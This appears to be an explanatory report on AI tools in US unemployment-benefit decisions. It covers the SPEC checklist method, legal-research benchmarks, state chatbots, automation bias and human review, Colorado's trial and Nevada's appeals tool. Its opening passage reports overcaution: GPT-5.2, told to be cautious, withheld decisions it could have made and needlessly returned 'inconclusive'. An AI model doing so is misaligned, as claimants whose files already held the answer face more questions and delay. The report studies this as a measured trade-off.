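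Greater caution made GPT-5.2 much better at recognising incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68% because it began to withhold decisions it could have made. The researchers also tried established techniques for improving a model's reasoning, such as having it work step by step or compare several lines of thought. Combined with instructions to look for gaps, these techniques produced correct answers in 84% to 96% of incomplete cases but only 50% to 74% of complete ones. Each needless "inconclusive" would mean another round of questions for a claimant whose file already contained the answer.

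### How the checklist method works

To avoid this trade-off, Afane and colleagues designed a method called SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It separates three tasks that a model would otherwise do at once:

1. List everything that the law and the agency's guide require for this kind of claim.
2. Compare each requirement with the facts, and mark it as satisfied or unaddressed.
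3. Review both steps, correct any mistakes, and judge whether the missing facts could change the outcome.

If no critical requirement remains open, the software decides. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists what the adjudicator needs to find out.

The method rests on the idea of an information gap. Let *R* be the set of legal requirements that apply to a claim and *F* the known facts. The information gap, *G*, is the set of requirements that the facts do not settle:

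*G* = { *r* in *R* : *F* does not settle *r* }

The paper's formula refers to requirements that the facts do not *satisfy*. Read literally, that includes a requirement the claimant plainly fails, which calls for a denial rather than more questions. The instructions for the second step make more sense because they flag requirements that the facts don't mention or cover only partly.

One of the researchers' cases resembles the warehouse clerk's. An employer permanently cut a worker's pay from $35 an hour to $25, citing its budget, and he quit within a week. Similar local jobs paid $32 to $38. Colorado's guidance sets two requirements:

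- *r*₁: the reduction was unreasonable. The adjudicator must consider whether it affected only this worker or everyone in the same class, whether similar workers accepted it, the state of the economy and the employer's finances.
- *r*₂: the worker objected and did not accept the new terms.

The size of the cut and the local pay rates suggest the cut was unreasonable, but the file does not show whether his colleagues' pay was cut too. He quit within a week, which suggests he did not accept the new terms, but he may have left without objecting. So on a strict reading, *G* = {*r*₁, *r*₂}. The software should defer and ask whose pay the employer cut and what the worker said about it.

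Suppose he replies that only his pay was cut, and sends an email in which he refused the lower rate. If the employer does not dispute this, the gap is filled and the claim will probably succeed. If he replies instead that he never objected, he fails *r*₂, and the claim fails whatever happened to his colleagues' pay. *r*₁ is still unresolved, but asking about it would only delay the decision. SPEC's third step is supposed to prevent such unnecessary questions by checking whether a gap could affect the outcome.

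### What an 89% score would mean in practice

Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC was right in 89% of both the complete and the incomplete cases. Its separate steps seem to matter, since overall accuracy fell to 78% when the researchers combined them into one. SPEC deferred more readily with GPT-5.2 and missed more gaps with Gemini 3, so an agency that switched models would have to test the system again.

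The result is encouraging, but the test included a smaller share of incomplete claims than an agency would see. Only 56% of the test cases were incomplete, whereas Afane and colleagues cite a study in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. If an agency ran SPEC on 1,000 new claims, 870 of them incomplete, and its accuracy stayed at 89%, SPEC would correctly defer about 774 of the incomplete claims and decide the other 96 too early. It would also decide about 116 of the 130 complete claims correctly. More than 40% of the decisions it issued would therefore be premature, though some of those would be right by luck. SPEC would still be useful for listing missing facts, but an agency could not safely let it issue decisions whenever it found no gap.

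The same researchers wrote the cases and designed the method, and they have not tested it on real case files. They do not report how adjudicators would have scored on the same 250 questions. They note that gaps in real cases are less clear-cut than a deleted sentence, since a statement may be vague or people may disagree about whether a fact matters.

Developers have released more capable models since late 2025, so current systems would probably score higher than those in the table. But more capable models are not necessarily better at declining to answer when they should. Afane and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test in which larger models were no better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models worse at it. That finding also comes from older models. Researchers can test newer models on the published Colorado questions, but outsiders can't repeat the test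 exactly because Colorado's internal guide is not public.

### Finding the right state law

The Colorado test supplied the relevant legal materials, whereas *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested whether AI can find and interpret the law. Hariri and Ho built LaborBench, a set of questions about unemployment law across the country, such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from federal law. The answers come from a 200-page comparison of state laws that lawyers at the U.S. Department of Labor spend about six months updating.

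The five models tested, all from 2024, included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. On yes-or-no questions, models working from memory averaged 54%, barely better than guessing. When they could search state statutes and regulations, the best reached about 70%. Results also varied by state. On a combined measure of missed and wrongly reported provisions, where 1 is perfect, the average was 0.81 for Arkansas and 0.52 for Virginia. A good national average could therefore mislead an agency in Virginia.

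In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues later tested two commercial research tools (Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI) and STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build. STARA keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, which a simple text search can separate from it.

| Tool | Correct answers | Existing provisions it found | "Yes" answers that were right |
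|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Of the commercial tools, Westlaw AI found nearly all the existing provisions but also reported many that did not exist, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the existing ones. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the explanation that accompanied each question. When they asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all of them, 12 of its 24 answers changed.

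The table includes the last row because the official answers contained mistakes. The researchers checked 181 cases in which STARA had apparently reported a law that did not exist, and in 135 of them the law was real and the Labor Department's lawyers had missed it. For example, the department listed financial hardship as California's only ground for waiving an overpayment, but the statute also allows a waiver if the claimant was not at fault and recovering the money would be unfair. Someone who relied on the official comparison might repay money she could have kept.

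The 135 omissions are about 8% of the 1,647 questions, so the lawyers and STARA were wrong about equally often. Tests rarely give any idea of human accuracy on the same task, and this comparison is rough because the researchers did not recheck questions on which STARA and the lawyers both found no relevant law. They also reviewed only STARA's errors in full, so its 92% can't be compared with the commercial tools' uncorrected scores. In a partial check, 5 of 47 apparent false reports by Westlaw AI turned out to be right, which suggests that a full correction would help it much less than it helped STARA.

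LaborBench is relevant to claims because software that starts from the wrong rule can reach the wrong result even if it applies every later step correctly. But deciding whether a particular claimant was at fault requires more than knowing that the state waives some overpayments.

### Chatbots that advise claimants

Many people ask a chatbot about the rules before an adjudicator sees their claim. Ho and colleagues audited the state benefit chatbots they could identify, and separately examined those that use generative AI to compose answers. They found vulnerabilities in tools that states had deployed with little evaluation. Indiana's chatbot misapplied a simple earnings test, an error that can mislead claimants even though the software cannot decide a claim.

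If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she qualifies for benefits, she will probably file a claim, and an adjudicator can correct the mistake. But someone wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never apply, which leaves no determination for her to appeal or for federal auditors to sample. This could be a common problem, since most unemployed Americans who don't apply already believe they are ineligible. An agency evaluating a chatbot therefore needs to know how many of its wrong answers would discourage an entitled person from applying, as well as how many it gives in total.

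Tests should also include questions about a person's own claim. A chatbot can state the earnings threshold correctly and still give the wrong answer when a claimant enters her wages and asks whether she meets it.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests shows whether AI can judge which of two people is telling the truth. In the Colorado test, the researchers instructed SPEC to accept any statement that nothing else in the file contradicted, and to treat a conflict between the claimant and the employer as a gap. This is sensible at first, because another question may resolve the conflict. But when asked again, the cook may repeat that his employer kept changing his shifts, and the employer may repeat that the cook was always late. The adjudicator then has to decide whom to believe, and software that keeps returning "inconclusive" doesn't help with that decision.

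The rule about uncontradicted statements also makes forgery hard to detect. The test cases were written summaries and did not include documents that might be fake. If a claimant supplied a convincing false payslip and the employer did not reply, SPEC would have no basis for flagging it. A system could do well on the Colorado test and still pay many fraudulent claims of the kind that states faced in 2020.

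The tests also provide little evidence of how well systems work when the law changes. Wisconsin suspended its work-search requirement from May 2020 to May 2021, so its model was trained on decisions made under two different rules. The agency said it turned the model on or off for work-search holds depending on whether the suspension applied. It did not use the model for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a new federal programme with too little history to train it on. Software that reads the current law can adapt faster, but it may also pick up old rules that remain in the statute book. On LaborBench, for example, STARA reported a Michigan benefit formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000.

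Finally, neither the Wisconsin audit nor the Colorado test reports error rates for different groups of claimants, and an average can hide large differences. For example, software that is wrong in 2% of 9,000 claims from fluent English speakers and 32% of 1,000 claims from people with limited English would have an overall error rate of only 5%. A system that defers correctly could also treat these groups differently. If people with limited English leave out necessary facts more often, the software will send more of their claims back for fact-finding, and they will wait longer to be paid.

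## Does human review catch the software's mistakes?

Wisconsin's projections and the Colorado question set measured the software's errors without human review. If a person reviews the output, the number of errors that reach claimants also depends on how many the reviewer catches. Research on police, judges and laboratory volunteers suggests that people often accept a machine's bad advice and sometimes reject its good advice. The evidence from benefit and employment offices is thinner and more mixed. In a randomised trial in Colorado, unemployment adjudicators edited most of what an AI tool drafted, but worked no better or faster with it than without it.

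### How a review goes wrong

Suppose software recommends refusing the cook's claim because his employer has a record of late arrivals, but the file also contains his statement that the employer kept changing his shifts. An adjudicator without a recommendation would read both accounts, but one who starts from the recommendation may just confirm that the late arrivals are on record and sign. Psychologists call this form of automation bias an error of commission, which means following wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the reviewer does nothing because the software flagged no problem. For example, the software might treat a disputed dismissal as an undisputed layoff, and the adjudicator might never open the employer's letter.

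Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Software can also affect people who don't simply defer to it. In experiments with simulated court cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to a defendant's risk once they had seen a risk score. Similarly, an adjudicator who sees a fraud score may think less about whether the claimant made an honest mistake.

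Some reviews fail even when the reviewer is unbiased. The file may lack the necessary facts, as it did in many of Michigan's staff-assisted cases. The reviewer may also have too little time, or good reason to hurry. Agreeing with a recommendation may take one click, while disagreeing requires finding evidence and writing reasons. An adjudicator who often disagrees will therefore close fewer cases than her colleagues, and when thousands of people are waiting, she knows that the delay hurts claimants too.

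Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. The judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. An adjudicator who rejected a correct recommendation to pay would wrongly deny benefits. An agency that responded to automation bias by telling staff to disagree with the software more often could make its decisions worse.

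### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the people who wrote these policies assumed officials could oversee software effectively and rarely cited evidence that they can.

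Agencies can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an official sign them, at least where no ruling like SCHUFA applies. Where people have a right to later review, the person harmed has to request it. Letting officials keep discretion helps only if they use it well, and in most of the studies Green reviews, people were poor at judging when to depart from an algorithm's advice.

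The more demanding policies call for meaningful involvement, which they suggest requires a reviewer to have the authority to disagree, understand how the system works and consider all the relevant information. Judges already have the authority to disagree, and many use it badly. Explanations are supposed to help reviewers understand the system, but in some experiments they led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Automation bias makes it difficult for reviewers to consider all the relevant information.

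Green also argues that staff are poorly suited to the task. An agency typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts more accurately than staff do, then asks those same staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

His second argument is that ineffective oversight is worse than none, because it reassures the public and the agency about software they might otherwise have rejected and leaves front-line staff to take the blame. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective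 and the commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An adjudicator who signs an incorrect determination could be blamed in the same way, even if her managers chose the software and gave her three minutes per case.

Green does not want governments to remove the human reviewer or to ban algorithms altogether. He proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual case to the decision to adopt the software, in two stages:

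1. The agency justifies the software in writing. It must show that the use is acceptable in principle, that the software is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not need more discretion than software can exercise. If staff are to oversee the software, the agency must also provide experimental evidence that they can do so and that decisions improve as a result.
2. The public or a democratically accountable body reviews the justification, and the agency may not use the software without approval. Green's models include Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

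The agency would also have to keep monitoring how staff use the software. Until it had evidence to the contrary, everyone would assume that human oversight did not work.

### How far the argument applies to benefit claims

Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when the decision is made. A benefits determination usually depends on something that has already happened, so errors should be easier to catch. An adjudicator who doubts a recommendation to refuse the clerk's claim, for example, can phone her employer and ask whose pay it cut. But reviewers can still miss errors they are able to check. Police officers in London could compare the faces in front of them, yet they judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

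Green acknowledges a well-known counterexample. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff had other information about the family and did not depend on the score to understand the case. The study suggests that reviewers with independent information can catch errors.

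Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives but treats this as a problem of institutional design. He distinguishes oversight by a person who helps make the decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards, because the two need different safeguards. His approach is compatible with much of Green's remedy. The main difference is that Green would presume that oversight fails, whereas Laux would expect it to fail at times and build in checks on the overseers.

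The most practical objection to Green's remedy is that it takes time. While an agency runs experiments and seeks approval, claimants stay in the existing process, which has its own delays and errors. In spring 2020, a public consultation on software for clearing held claims would have cost many people weeks of income. A legislature could allow emergency use for a fixed period, but then the agency would be using the software before anyone knew whether staff could oversee it, which is what Green wants to prevent.

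### Employment offices and civil servants

The best-known figure on how often employment staff overrule software comes from Poland. From 2014, its local employment offices used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. People in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, had access to the least help. Staff could change the profile the computer calculated, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Explanations included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of its legal basis.

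The Polish data don't show how many of the profiles were wrong. They also don't capture one way that staff may have exercised judgement. Staff conducted the interview and entered the answers, so a counsellor who wanted a different profile could have influenced the result by how she recorded an answer. She would then have had no reason to change the profile.

Experiments can test whether people defer to software more than they defer to human advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three such experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation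 bias in this sense.

The participants may still have been poor reviewers. People can also follow a human expert too readily, and the resulting mistakes cost a claimant just as much. In one of the experiments with the public, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they may have been unusually alert. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. A short survey exercise also can't reproduce the effect of reviewing similar recommendations all day for a year.

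### What an override rate can show

The low override rate in Poland could mean that staff are rubber-stamping the software's recommendations, or that the recommendations are usually right. The table compares two imaginary offices that each review 1,000 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff corrected | 9 | 20 |
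| Right recommendations that staff made wrong | 1 | 60 |
| Override rate | 1% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2 | 140 |

Staff in Office B override the software eight times as often, yet they end up with more wrong decisions than the software made alone. A manager who looked only at override rates would think Office B's staff were the more careful reviewers.

An override rate becomes informative when the agency also knows how often the software is wrong. Staff can't correct more recommendations than they change, so:

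catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

Staff changed fewer than 1% of the Polish profiles. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, staff caught less than a tenth of the errors, but if only 0.5% were wrong, they could have caught them all. Finding out would require an independent check of the profiles, and a profile has no clear right answer to check against. For determinations, however, an agency could directly estimate the share of errors that staff catch by planting known errors among the cases they review.

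### Colorado's randomised trial

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that drafts fact-finding questions. They worked with the U.S. Department of Labor and Colorado's unemployment agency, and began by watching adjudicators. Many adjudicators kept their own banks of questions in spreadsheets. For each claim, they searched for a suitable question, copied it into the agency's system and rewrote it to fit. New staff had trouble knowing what to ask.

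The tool works in two steps. One model reads the claimant's application and the employer's reply and suggests topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among these and can add instructions. A second model then drafts questions for the claimant or employer, which she can edit, delete or add to. The researchers trained this second model on 46,000 examples, using questions written by adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. Both models are small versions of Meta's Llama 3, chosen because they could run inside the agency's secure system without sending claimants' data elsewhere. They are much less capable than the leading models of 2026.

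Eight adjudicators worked on old claims from people who had quit, ten claims a week, using the tool one week and working unaided the next. The researchers randomly chose who started with the tool. They drew 200 claims from a pool of 94,279 and assigned each to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. For comparison, they also had the tool write questions on its own and retrieved the questions the agency had sent when it originally handled each claim. The trial randomised only the adjudicators' work with and without the tool.

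To score quality, six people from the agency's quality assurance team and senior management compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written each one. They made 1,598 comparisons on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one draft to a strong preference for the other. The researchers chose rankings over a scoring sheet because a set of questions can be good or bad in many ways, and a reviewer has to weigh all of them when choosing which set to send.

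| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear difference |
| Tool alone or historical questions | 90 | Tool 54%, historical 31% |
| Adjudicator alone or historical questions | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, historical 26% |
| Adjudicator with tool or tool alone | 202 | Strongly favoured the adjudicator with the tool |

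Adjudicators finished a draft four seconds faster on average with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They dealt with some simple claims more quickly, but on complex ones editing took up the time the tool saved. Their questionnaires became slightly longer, from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3. They chose to ask questions in 87% of claims with or without the tool, so it did not lead them to contact people unnecessarily.

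All eight adjudicators still rated the tool somewhat or very useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half thought it saved them time. These answers would probably have led an agency that relied on a staff survey to buy the tool.

Comparing the tool with past practice would also have favoured buying it. Magesh and colleagues describe its advantage over the historical questions as significant, but the statistical evidence is weak, because a gap that large would arise about one time in ten if reviewers had no preference. More importantly, unaided adjudicators in the trial beat the historical questions by at least as much. They may have been more skilled than average, since the agency selected them. They also had no backlog to clear and saw the relevant facts on one screen, and they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. If the trial had not included an unaided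 group, the researchers could have credited the tool with an improvement that people achieved without it.

The tool may help some staff more than others. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it, and the pair's work caught up with their colleagues'. This could matter a great deal to an agency training hundreds of new staff in a recession. But the finding depends on two people, and the researchers grouped participants by how helpful they found the tool, not by experience. A trial with new adjudicators would be needed to confirm that it helps them.

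### Why the result may not carry over to recommendations

The adjudicators in Colorado sent only 22% of the tool's drafts unchanged and replaced about 1% almost entirely, and their edits improved the questions. If the tool had narrowed their attention to the topics it raised, their drafts should have been worse than those of the unaided group, but on average they were not. This is evidence that staff can work with software without deferring to it.

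However, reviewing a draft question is different from reviewing a recommended decision. The adjudicator can delete an irrelevant question, and if she misses it, the claimant answers an unnecessary question. When software recommends a denial, she has to convince herself that the recommendation is wrong before she rejects it. Magesh and colleagues did not test whether adjudicators would reject wrong recommendations. They also did not measure whether better questions led to more accurate determinations, because nobody sent the new questions to claimants.

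Research in other fields suggests that how well people work with AI depends on the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and the results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Approving a recommended denial is a decision task, while writing fact-finding questions is a creation task.

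The Colorado trial comes close to the experiment that Green would require before adoption. By his standard, the agency would have no grounds to give the tool to experienced staff, since it did not improve their work. The agency would therefore save money that it might have spent if it had relied on staff satisfaction or evidence from past files. But automation bias is least likely to appear in a trial with willing participants and no backlog. An agency that tested a recommendation tool this way could find that its staff reviewed carefully during the trial but became less careful under pressure.

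### Nevada's appeals tool

Nevada's unemployment agency has gone further than Colorado by having software recommend the outcome of appeals. A state employee called a referee hears each appeal and issues a written ruling. The agency now transcribes the hearing, and a system built on Google's software reads the transcript and the documents, looks up the relevant law and drafts a ruling. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the agency planned in 2024 to have a referee review each draft and either sign it or revise it. If the referee disagreed with the draft, the agency would investigate the discrepancy. These investigations could help the agency find faults in the software, but they also mean that referees attract scrutiny only when they disagree with it.

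Nevada DETR has given very different accounts of the progress of its AI tool for unemployment appeals. In May 2025, Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* described the tool as already in use and quoted the agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, as saying that a task that took hours now took five minutes. The agency's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported that the tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75%, and CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) gave its accuracy as 99.99%. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to introduce it within weeks. The 2025 results therefore probably came from tests or limited use.

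The delay occurred because the tool was not accurate enough. During testing, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not take information from all the documents in an appeal. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said that both problems had been fixed, but that teaching the system to rule accurately was taking much longer than expected. The project's total budget had reached $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million.

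The contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning that state workers judge nine in ten draft rulings to be correct. The state wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher. At 90%, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees working alone would get 50 wrong, they would have to catch at least half of the tool's errors to keep the number of wrong rulings from rising, and more than half if they also changed some correct drafts. Nevada has not published how often referees make mistakes without the tool, so the share of errors they need to catch is unknown.

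If the state's workers read the tool's reasoning before forming their own view of a case, automation bias could lead them to judge its draft too favorably, which would inflate the success rate. A 90% success rate is also less impressive if most appeals end the same way. In Wisconsin in 2019, software that upheld every determination would have agreed with the judges in 65% of claimants' appeals.

### Can a careful review take five minutes?

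Stanfield told Route Fifty that the software takes two minutes to produce a draft and the referee takes another three to five to check it for errors. He argued that this is enough time because the referee took part in the hearing and knows what to look for. This is the best argument for Nevada's arrangement. Unlike the staff in Michigan, the referee has heard both sides, can judge whether a witness was believable and has the authority to decide. Like the child welfare workers in Allegheny County, she has information that did not come from the software.

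Hearings can last up to five hours. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, even a one-hour hearing produces a 9,000-word transcript, which takes more than half an hour to read. A referee with five minutes to review a draft can only compare it with her memory and notes. She would probably notice a wrong result in a case she remembered well. She would be less likely to notice that the draft misdated a warning or left out an answer that supported the claimant, particularly if she had held several other hearings since.

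By March 2026 the agency was giving a longer estimate. A spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the five that the tool needs. Without AI, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours. With the tool and a 30-minute review, a complex three-hour ruling would take about 35 minutes, roughly 80% less, but a simple 10-minute ruling would take at least 15. The agency could avoid slowing down simple rulings by using the tool only for complex appeals, but a quick check is most likely to miss something in those cases.

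Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the agency would save the time it hoped to save only if the review was "very cursory". The Colorado trial partly supports her, since careful editing used up all the time the tool saved. But a referee's ruling takes much longer to write than a few questions, so the software could save writing time even if the referee checked its work thoroughly. Shah's objection is convincing if the review takes five minutes, but less so if it takes 30.

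Pressure to work quickly could make referees spend less time on review than officials estimate. In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who regularly rejected drafts would become the bottleneck in a process designed for speed, and would know it. The pressure has eased as Nevada's backlog of appeals has shrunk, from more than 40,000 in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024. The tool had not yet launched by then, so it can't explain most of the drop, although Stanfield later gave it some of the credit. A recession could quickly rebuild the backlog, and an agency that had come to depend on five-minute rulings might not have enough referees to spend longer on each case.

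An error that the referee misses is also hard to correct. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a Nevada district court can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If the software invented a fact and the referee signed the ruling, a court might have to accept that fact. In the same article, Amy Perez, who later worked on the Colorado trial, said that agencies should use such tools only after establishing that they're at least as good as a person.

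Nevada has since begun using the tool, according to *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, September 2026). State senator Dina Neal wants to know how often the state's AI systems have made mistakes that needed a human response and did not get one. No one has reviewed the systems' failures or looked for automation bias. In August 2026, a legislative committee approved her proposal for a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions. The legislature will consider the bill in the session that begins in February 2027. Neal expects agencies to reply that everything is fine, and says she will then ask for an audit.

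## Which decisions should software make alone, and how much review do the others need?

An agency should let software pay claims from undisputed layoffs without waiting for a person, but should not let it find anyone guilty of fraud. Most other decisions fall between these two, and how much review they need depends on how often the software is wrong, how badly its errors hurt people, and whether a reviewer would notice them. An agency that requires a person to approve everything ignores how often the software is wrong and whether reviewers would notice. Accuracy alone is not enough reason to leave a decision to software, even if it is more accurate than staff, because some errors hurt people more than others.

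### What automation offers

An agency can't handle a recession's surge in claims by hiring more staff. Federal money for running the program rises and falls with the number of claims, so it is lowest just before a surge. It fell by about 32% in real terms between 2010 and 2019, according to Ho and colleagues. When California's agency took on extra staff in 2020, training them made some tasks take two to five times as long. Software that can process a thousand layoff claims correctly can process a million at little extra cost.

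Adjudicators would then have more time for claims like the cook's, which need phone calls and judgment, but only if the agency keeps its adjudicators. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), a legal critique of automated government decisions, reported that Florida cut its benefits department's staff by 43% after automating. Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years.

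Staff may also use the time the software saves them to check its work. After Connecticut introduced a bot to prepare food assistance renewals, the average time to a decision went up. Ho and colleagues report that officials blamed this partly on poor training. Workers distrusted the bot and repeated its work, and some thought its requests for review came from a colleague who was avoiding difficult cases.

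The other main argument for automation is consistency. Two adjudicators can disagree about the clerk's 16% pay cut, but a fixed program will treat identical files identically. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) uses criminal sentencing to warn about giving people more discretion. Until 2005, American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked like a simple algorithm written on paper. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

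But consistency is worth having only if the rule is right. Michigan's logic trees produced so many false accusations because they treated everyone who missed a deadline the same way. It seems sensible to follow Citron and automate decisions where treating people alike matters more than adapting the decision to each person's circumstances. That would include applying the earnings test but not settling disputes about why someone quit.

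Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also questions the common assumption that a human decision is more respectful. In a busy benefits office, a claimant may have to explain her failings to a stranger who judges her in minutes and might dislike her. She may prefer a machine that doesn't judge her. This is plausible for someone reporting on a weekly form that she was too depressed to look for work, but less so for the cook, whose employer has called him unreliable and who probably wants somebody to listen to his side. Huq calls his examples suggestive, and none of them measures what benefit claimants prefer.

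### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq argues more broadly that people have no general right to have a human decide their case. Due process requires a procedure that keeps the overall risk of error acceptably low, but it has never guaranteed each individual a correct result. If software makes fewer mistakes than staff, requiring staff to decide means more people get the wrong result.

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious employee looked into it. Her case seems to show that everyone refused by an automated system should be able to reach a person.

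Huq replies that reviewers would also hear from people the software had correctly refused, and would wrongly approve some of them. Those who ask for a review may be the people with the most money or education, not necessarily those with the best case. He also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode risk scores. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software would have to meet industry performance standards and could not rely on flawed training data.

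This seriously challenges the idea that adding a person always helps, but much of Huq's evidence comes from predictions about reoffending, where the reviewer may have little information that the software lacks. In an unemployment claim, the deciding fact is often one that the claimant knows but nobody has written down. Michigan reversed some of its fraud findings only after staff had spoken to the claimant.

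Huq himself thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little data or where the question has an ethical or normative element. Whether a reasonable person would have quit over a 16% pay cut is partly a normative question, so his argument supports automating the arithmetic in the clerk's claim but not the decision on good cause. He was writing about predictive software, before language models could read a claimant's explanation. That ability weakens the objection that a machine can't listen, though the Colorado test showed that the models may still miss what a claimant has left out.

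Langford (2020) argues that critics of automated decisions should rely on evidence and compare machine failures with human ones. The same standard applies to agencies that call their software more accurate than their staff without having measured how accurate their staff are.

### Being heard and getting reasons

A claimant can't contest a decision she doesn't understand. Citron found that benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and rules used at each step, so the agencies could not tell people why they had lost their benefits. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a more recent report by two American advocacy groups, describes the same problem. Notices are vague or contradictory, agencies sometimes withhold details as a vendor's intellectual property, and few claimants can afford a technical expert.

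This objection is strong against many existing systems but weaker against automation itself. A rule-based program can log every step, which is more than most adjudicators do, and Citron's own remedy is to require such logs. The objection is stronger against language models, because the reasons a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer. An agency can still check whether the file and the law support those reasons, as it would with an adjudicator's reasons.

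The right to a hearing may also protect people less after an automated decision, because the hearing officer may presume that the computer is right. Courts disqualify hearing officers for having a personal connection to one side, but not for trusting a computer too much. Citron recommends that agencies train hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding. She cites research in which training made people scrutinise a system's suggestions more closely, but Green found that the bias often persists after training. Written reasons would at least give a court something to examine.

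### Who is responsible for the rules?

When programmers translate a law into code, they have to interpret it, and sometimes they change it. Colorado's system asked people applying for food stamps whether they were beggars. It may also have applied unlawful income limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Citron argues that such errors amount to new rules that the public had no chance to comment on. Programming costs can also affect which policies officials adopt. A legal aid worker told her that technology specialists in Massachusetts had talked officials out of policies that would be expensive to program.

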